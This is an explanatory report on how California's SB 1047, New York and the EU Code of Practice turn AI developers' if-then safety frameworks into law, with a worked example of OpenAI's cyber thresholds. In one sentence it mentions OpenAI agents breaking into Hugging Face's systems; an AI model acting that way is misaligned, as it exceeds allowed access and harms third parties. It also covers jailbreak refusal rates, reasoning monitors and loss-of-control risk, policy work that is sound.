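# If-then AI safety frameworks in law: California, New York and the European Union

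## If-then safety frameworks and the ways a law can use them

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer of the form "if a model has capability X, we will apply safeguard Y or not proceed". The capability is a dangerous one, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The safeguard might be a filter that blocks certain requests, or stronger protection against theft of the model. Since 2023 the leading developers have published documents, generally called safety frameworks, that contain such promises and describe how they test for the capabilities. Each company has its own name for the document (Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, Preparedness Framework at OpenAI, Frontier Safety Framework at Google DeepMind).

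If-then safety frameworks began as voluntary policy. Since 2024 California, New York and the European Union have tried to turn them into law. The results include a vetoed bill, laws that require developers to publish a framework and follow it, and a European code backed by fines. These attempts also offer some evidence about what kind of binding limit on advanced AI a legislature will pass. One candidate is the tripwire, a rule that permits development until a stated condition occurs and then requires a restriction or a halt. An if-then commitment is a tripwire that a company sets for itself.

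### One commitment, from threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. The company thinks AI could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in each of these areas. OpenAI set two capability thresholds for each area, High and Critical. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework requires action.

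In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

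Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse that meet a standard in the framework's appendix. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those stronger safeguards, and the framework instructs it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has.

OpenAI applied the rule in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It tightened security and paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

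OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave the results of further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

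In the same post, the company judged its safeguards good enough for release. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Automated monitors would watch its reasoning and actions and stop anything that looked unauthorized.

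The commitment slowed OpenAI down somewhat, though the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on the largest planned run, which the company restarted on 28 August. But OpenAI gives two reasons for slowing down: the Astra results and a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The pause was also partial, since work that met the new security requirements continued. This is looser than the complete halt in the 2025 text, unless the new requirements count as the missing Critical standard.

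OpenAI made every decision in this sequence. It set the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, chose the extent of the pause and assessed its own safeguards. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. A law can intervene at any of these points, and the laws differ mostly in where they do so.

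### From company policy to a proposal for regulation

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates that company's first version to 17 May 2024. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its policy would press its own staff to finish safeguards in time, push competitors to adopt similar policies, and perhaps "go on to inform AI laws".

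On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's publication, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it had chosen them, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's press release, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies were to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", but they set the thresholds themselves, and the commitments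 carried no penalty.

Compliance was uneven. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks as of late 2025. The list includes ten of the original sixteen but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) made the fullest early case for carrying the idea into regulation. He had worked with METR on the basic idea in 2023. His main example is a model that could advise a malicious person on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. If the model's advice gave that person a substantial chance of success (he suggests more than 10%), the model would cross the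 tripwire. The developer could then deploy it only in ways that reliably kept such advice from a determined user, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

The scheme appeals to Karnofsky because people can accept it without agreeing on how close the danger is. Someone who expects such a model next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never exist expects to pay for little beyond some testing. This argument is as much political as technical, and it is the main reason to think that a tripwire might pass where an outright limit would fail.

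He also outlined a rough timetable. Companies would spend a year or two publishing voluntary commitments and learning which ones were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation could then build on what had worked, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now". In 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments, but he argued that regulation should ultimately be stricter than the rules companies would choose for themselves. He warned that voluntary commitments could not be expected to restrain companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that falling costs would bring in more developers, some of whom would not follow the same practices.

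The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges several weaknesses. No test can fully rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. If-then commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because there is no single moment at which to stop. Uneven enforcement could also hold back careful developers while careless ones continued. For that last problem, METR had proposed an escape clause that would let a company continue if others were scaling up dangerously anyway. Law offers a different remedy, because a statute binds competitors at the same time, at least within its territory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rests on the same reasoning. The company now sets out what the whole industry should do at each capability threshold, but does not promise to follow these recommendations alone.

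### Compute decides who, capability decides what

A capability threshold is of little use for deciding which companies a law should cover. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, and a legislature does not want to make every small software firm test its models for weapons-related capabilities. The laws therefore also use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies to a model. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

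A standard rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

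Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is almost ten times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but 4% below California's threshold of 10^26. The model would therefore give its developer duties under the EU law but not under California's. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the EU threshold with about 4.2 trillion training tokens and California's with about 41.7 trillion. The rule covers only the main training run. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), add to the total and could put this model above 10^26 where a law counts them.

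Training compute is easy to estimate in advance and hard to dispute, but it is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before, so a fixed compute threshold may miss a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute, or catch a large but harmless one. These errors are tolerable if a law uses the threshold only to decide which developers must run tests, but much less so if it also decides which ones must stop.

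Capability thresholds track the danger itself, but it can be very hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic activated its stricter protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, it reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, that this did not prove the risk was high, and that a long laboratory trial had produced ambiguous results. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. A company can take precautions despite the uncertainty, but a regulator that wants to block a release may have to defend its reading of the same evidence in court.

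### Five duties, from weakest to strongest

A law that takes up if-then commitments can require five different things of a developer. What separates them is mainly who sets the threshold.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure duty | Publish or report something, such as its framework, a test result or an incident | The developer sets the capability threshold; the law sets what to disclose |
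| 2. Adherence duty | Follow the framework it wrote for itself | The developer, whose own threshold then binds it |
| 3. Substantive standard | Meet a level of safety fixed by law, whatever its own framework contains | The legislature, or a regulator acting for it |
| 4. Release prohibition | Keep back any model that poses more than a stated level of risk | The legislature, with a regulator or court to apply it |
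| 5. Shutdown capability | Be able to turn a model off, including during training | The legislature, which can use compute as the trigger because the ability has to exist before testing |

Astra shows how much these duties differ. Under a disclosure duty, OpenAI would have to publish its framework and perhaps its test results, but could then release the model on any terms. An adherence duty would make the 2025 text enforceable. A regulator could ask whether the partial pause in August satisfied the instruction to halt, and could penalize the company if it did not. A company's tripwire gains legal force only with an adherence duty, and only if the company wrote one.

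That dependence is the obvious weakness of the second step. A developer that knows a promise will bind it has a reason to promise less, or to revise the promise when it becomes burdensome. The effect also depends on which document the law binds. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the European code, drawing on the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, and said some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. A duty to follow the legal document may leave a developer as free as before to change its more ambitious voluntary one.

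Under a substantive standard, the developer's own view is no longer decisive. Suppose a hypothetical law required any model with Critical cyber abilities to refuse 99% of the requests in an official test. Astra, which scored 91.5% on a comparable test, would fail even if OpenAI was satisfied with its other safeguards. The developer could still choose how to reach the required figure. A release prohibition regulates the outcome directly. It applies the Seoul promise without the company's discretion, so the model cannot be released if the remaining risk is above the legal level, and an official or a judge can reject OpenAI's finding that its safeguards were sufficient.

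A shutdown requirement comes last because it applies to a model that is already running, after every earlier check has failed. It is not necessarily the most expensive of the five, since a developer might well prefer building an off switch to losing a product launch. It is hardest on developers who publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. A law therefore has to either exempt those copies or in effect restrict open release.

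In February 2026 Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, returned to the subject in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He observed that having a framework had become a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing. He did not think anyone had come near to a law requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his view, this was because legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them yet does. His assessment puts regulation at the first two steps of the scale above. The European code does not fit this assessment well, because it contains a duty not to proceed when risks are unacceptable.

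## California's SB 1047: the vetoed bill that would have barred unsafe releases

In August 2024, eighteen months before Karnofsky's assessment, the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which contained all five duties. It would have required developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, take reasonable care against catastrophe, hold back models that were still too dangerous, and keep the ability to switch their models off. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

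### Covered models and critical harm

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models", those whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers estimated this cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

The compute and cost conditions coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. At a higher price, every model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so only the compute threshold matters. At half the price, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million, and a developer could double it before the law applied. Computing power tends to get cheaper, so the cost condition would probably have come to determine which models were covered. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute threshold every year. It could not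 have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation, so it could not have extended the law to a cheaper model, however dangerous.

The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. A company that spent less would have had none. The original developer would still have had duties concerning copies of its model, including copies that others had combined with their own software. This became one of the main complaints about the bill.

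"Critical harm" covered four kinds of disaster:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
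- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for mass casualties. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that the bill would still cover, for example, a model that pieced together obscure virology papers, as an expert might, to help someone release a bioweapon. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three groups that sponsored the bill.

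### Duties before training and before release

The bill would have required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse and to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure, state when the developer would shut the model down, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy, carry out the protocol as written, and review it every year.

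SB 1047 added a substantive standard to keep developers from promising too little. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would satisfy a separate legal duty to take reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law. In judging that care, a court could consider the protocol's quality, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. This comparison might have raised the standard over time as the more careful companies improved.

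The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, stopping a model's training and every copy under their control. Copies on other people's machines were exempt. Newsom revived the shutdown idea in 2026. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to cut off their customers in a similar way, and had to check the identity and purpose of anyone buying enough computation to train a covered model. These rules applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which a run of 10^26 operations takes about twelve days.

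Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable.

### The ban on use and release

Section 22603(c) would have barred a developer from using a covered model or making it available to others "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The only exceptions were uses exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law.

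The ban therefore also covered use inside the company. If a model was too dangerous to sell, the developer could not use it to write the company's own software either. But the clause did not stop the developer from training such a model or keeping it afterward. OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter on this point because it requires a halt to development at the Critical level.

This clause is the fourth step on the scale of duties. The duty of reasonable care, one step below, concerns the developer's conduct, while the ban concerns the risk that remains at the end. A company could take every sensible precaution, follow an excellent protocol fully, and still be barred from releasing its model. In practice, a court might have struggled to distinguish the two duties, because the bill did not define "unreasonable".

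The clause barring unsafe releases had an if-then form, but its condition was much vaguer than the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The developer would have been the first to judge whether the condition was met. No state body would have licensed models or approved releases in advance. If the Attorney General disagreed with a developer's judgment, the Attorney General would have had to sue.

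### Audits, the board and penalties

From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

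The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, including experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The Government Operations Agency would have needed the Board's approval before its compute thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance took effect, but the Board would have had no power over individual models.

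The bill capped the civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a developer's first violation, and at 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. The state could have collected these penalties, including for breaking the release ban, only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

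In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that the Attorney General could still enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach". Calvin was less worried, because California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. Both points seem right, so the Attorney General could have tried to stop a release in advance but would have had to persuade a judge that a disaster was a real prospect.

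### Three floor votes and ten amended versions

The bill met little opposition at first. According to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, the same day sixteen companies made their voluntary commitments in Seoul. Opposition grew over the summer. The last Assembly committee approved the bill 11 to 3, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day.

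Legislators amended the bill ten times. An early version, which LegiPlex reproduces, centered on a capability test. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. This required developers to predict the capabilities of a model that did not yet exist. By June, legislators had removed the test, and the duties applied to every covered model.

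The largest changes came in August. The table compares the final text with the version before those changes, based on Calvin's overview and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

| Provision | Before August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that triggers the ban | The model "can cause or enable" critical harm | The model "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
| Conduct the ban covers | Commercial or public use, and release | Almost any use, and release |
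| Developer's standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties on developers | Available without harm | Only after harm or with an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a larger board |
| Compliance document | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

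The amendments mostly weakened the bill, but they also started audits two years sooner and extended the ban to use inside the company. The change from "can" to "will" probably mattered most. Whether a model can cause a catastrophe depends largely on its capabilities, which a developer can test, but whether it will cause one also depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards hold and whether anyone tries to cause one. The final wording left a developer more room to argue that a dangerous capability was under control, and gave the Attorney General more to prove.

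### Opponents and supporters

*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the bill as a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments" the largest AI companies had already made. The companies had already committed to the testing and the protocols. The release ban also resembled the Seoul promise, except that a court would have made the final decision instead of the companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all made the Seoul promise, and they all opposed SB 1047.

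OpenAI (2024) argued that biological weapons and similar dangers are matters of national security, which federal agencies are better equipped to handle. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This is nearly true, since the letter mentions the protocols, the Attorney General and the Board only as examples of a state doing a federal job.

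Google told legislators that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, objected in a June letter to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. The Washington Examiner quoted the letter in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) that a developer might run all the proper tests and still be liable after someone else altered its model and caused harm.

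The final text partly met this objection by making the developer responsible only for harms its model had materially enabled, but the underlying conflict remained. Anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Open release of a sufficiently capable model might therefore be an unreasonable risk however careful the developer had been, and the bill would then have prohibited it. Critics saw this as a threat to research and small companies, but for anyone who took the danger seriously, it was the purpose of the bill.

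The most detailed political criticism came from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter of 7 August, posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that no standardized tests could show with confidence whether a model might cause critical harm. She thought the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also expected the shutdown requirement to deter entrepreneurs from building products on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. The exemption for downloaded copies would not have protected businesses that rely on a model running on the developer's own servers from such a shutdown.

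On 15 August Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California sent their objections to Newsom. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the amendments had greatly improved the bill but that it still should not pass. They argued that controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons would do more good, and that a ban in California could not keep out a model released in another state. They did support the whistleblower protections, a planned public computing cluster and the new requirement to publish safety protocols, which are mostly at the bottom of the scale of duties.

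Anthropic moved from conditional opposition to cautious support. In July, Anthropic (2024) said it would not back the bill as it stood. It wanted developers to write and publish protocols without the state prescribing their content. Under its proposal, the state would act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to produce or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help decide whether the company was liable. Anthropic took this position because applying its own framework to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities", and it feared that the state would lock in poor practices.

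The August amendments adopted many of these suggestions, including removing the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. In its August letter, Anthropic valued the clearer liability for foreseeable misuse and the duty to be honest about safety practices, which some companies had not adopted or had described only vaguely.

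Elon Musk, the owner of the AI company xAI, also gave cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He wrote on X that he had long favored regulating AI like any other technology that could endanger the public. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year. Kokotajlo told CalMatters, in an article that LAist published, that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

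### The veto message

Newsom (2024) began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* by writing that the bill would require developers and cloud providers to adopt "certain safeguards and policies" against catastrophic harm, and would create a board to oversee them. He wrote almost nothing else about its contents and did not mention the release ban, the shutdown requirement or the audits.

He then noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and that the legislature had sent him other bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks" such as deepfakes and privacy threats. Both points match the House Democrats' concerns about the state's economy and existing harms, though neither is an argument against SB 1047.

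SB 1047 used a model's cost and computation to determine which developers had duties, and the model's risk to determine whether they could release it. For this bill, Newsom therefore presented a false choice when he said the key to the debate was whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

He also wrote that a law for only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove equally dangerous or worse. This objection has some force, since the bill would never have let the state regulate a model that cost less than $100 million. The obvious remedy is a broader law covering more companies, yet he ends the same passage with a worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public.

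Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting, helped to make critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from an industry-backed coalition, had similarly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Regulating by use makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, which may both draft a shop's emails and answer questions about pathogens. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on the developer, not the shop. A thief or a terrorist could misuse the developer's model regardless of how its ordinary customers used it.

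Newsom went on to agree with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. "Safety protocols must be adopted", he wrote, and the consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He disagreed with the view, which was OpenAI's main argument, that the state had no role in national security risks. He accepted that a California-only law "may well be warranted", provided it rested on evidence, including "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain that phrase, which presumably means a study of how fast dangerous abilities are developing. As an example of the right approach, he cited federal work on guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears in Lofgren's letter of 7 August.

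Taken at face value, Newsom's veto message was mainly an objection to the compute threshold and a demand for better evidence. He did not seem to oppose binding duties as such, although a governor risks little by praising enforceable rules in general while vetoing a particular one. He also did not reject conditional limits. His preference for regulating actual risks rather than model size fits a capability threshold quite well, and the early version of the bill had contained a capability test of sorts. His demand for evidence is more of an obstacle, because if a state must demonstrate a danger before it can legislate against it, a tripwire for abilities that no model yet has may never qualify.

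Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been the decisive ones. LAist reported that he had warned at a symposium in May that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it over-regulated AI. A governor's staff can also ask a legislature to fix a faulty threshold. Senator Scott Wiener raised this in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, saying he would have welcomed the criticism "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill".

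Wiener also accused Newsom of contradicting himself by arguing "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". That is a little unfair, because a law that sorted systems by use could consistently cover a small, dangerous one and exempt a large, harmless one. But it would need another way to deal with a general-purpose model that can help build a weapon, and Newsom did not propose one. He announced instead that he would work with a group of experts including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Wiener said he looked forward to working with them the following year. He pointed out that until then, companies building extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

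## The EU Code of Practice: risk levels set in advance and a duty not to proceed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the European Union already had a binding law that covered the most capable models, the AI Act, which had entered into force on 1 August. Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use, much as Newsom's veto message recommended, and sets strict rules for uses such as hiring. A separate chapter places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models, regardless of how their customers use them.

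These duties are brief and vague. The detail is in a Code of Practice that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it. The duty not to proceed when a model's risks are unacceptable comes from the Code.

### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 51 of the Act determines which models have "systemic risk" and therefore carry the heaviest duties. The term means large-scale harm arising from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047, regardless of what the training cost. A provider (a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold.

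CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold (CSET, 2025). Providers of smaller general-purpose models, from about 10^23 FLOP, have only lighter duties on transparency and copyright.

The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter thought the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would soon be too low. In a statement published with the chapter, they said they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. A training run of that size costs $10 million at 10^18 operations per dollar, the price at which SB 1047's two thresholds coincided. The drafters asked the Commission to raise the threshold or to consider capabilities as well. A cost condition like SB 1047's would have kept the group small, but it would also have excluded any dangerous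 model that was cheap to train.

Article 55 contains the duties themselves. As CSET summarizes them, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- test the model to find systemic risks and reduce them
- assess any systemic risks the model may pose, and mitigate them
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They set a very general substantive standard, because they bind a developer whatever its own framework contains. But Article 55 sets no level of risk at which mitigation is sufficient and does not mention capability thresholds.

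Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, organizes the drafting. Until the EU has a formal technical standard, providers can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the 2025 Code is adequate for this purpose.

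Signing therefore changes how a provider proves compliance but not its legal duties. A signatory can point to the Code, which the Commission says reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Act reserves that phrase for formal standards, so the protection is probably a little weaker than the phrase suggests. The Commission could still find that a signatory had breached Article 55.

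### What a provider must assess

The Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, consists of ten commitments. In the first, a provider commits to adopting a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks of this kind, but the Code makes the contents compulsory.

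The framework must set out the provider's risk levels, how the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it would need at each level. It must also estimate when the provider expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level it has reached so far. The provider can give this unusual forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution. It must also explain whether anyone outside the company, including a government, has a say in the decision to proceed. The provider must finish the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

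Every provider must then assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

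The first three correspond roughly to SB 1047's critical harms, but the fourth has no counterpart in that bill. The Code also omits SB 1047's damage thresholds, so a provider does not need to show that a model could cause $500 million in losses for the risk to count.

The four named risks are a minimum, and a provider must also look for others under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include discrimination, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. These conditions exclude many of the everyday harms that Lofgren and Newsom wanted California to address first, most of which come from ordinary models.

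For each risk, the provider gathers general information from sources such as the scientific literature, past incidents and interviews with experts. In what the Code calls risk modelling, it then writes scenarios and works out the steps by which the model could lead to the harm. For a biological risk, the steps might be choosing a pathogen, obtaining it, growing it and releasing it. The provider can then design tests for the steps where a model's help would matter most. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a rating such as "moderate".

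The tests must be at least state-of-the-art and include open-ended exploration as well as fixed benchmarks. The provider must also try to bring out the model's full ability, since a model that fails a test for lack of a good prompt or the right tools may still be dangerous. The framework must specify when lighter tests take place between full assessments, for instance after a set time or amount of training compute.

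After release, the provider must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if there is any. The provider normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These evaluators examine the model itself, whereas SB 1047 relied on an annual audit of the developer's compliance.

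Newsom had asked for evidence of "demonstrable risks" before California regulated. The Code starts from the precautionary principle, which allows action before the science is complete, and tells providers to extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks. A danger that no existing model poses can therefore justify a tripwire under the Code, which is close to Karnofsky's original idea.

### Where the tripwire sits

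Measures 4.1 and 4.2 contain the if-then commitment. Under Measure 4.1, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers" for each risk. These tiers amount to capability thresholds. They must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, but they can also take account of other factors, such as how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For risks other than the four the Code names, a provider can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

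The provider then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the tests, that the tests missed something, and that the safeguards fail or someone gets around them.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must withhold the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must then add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding.

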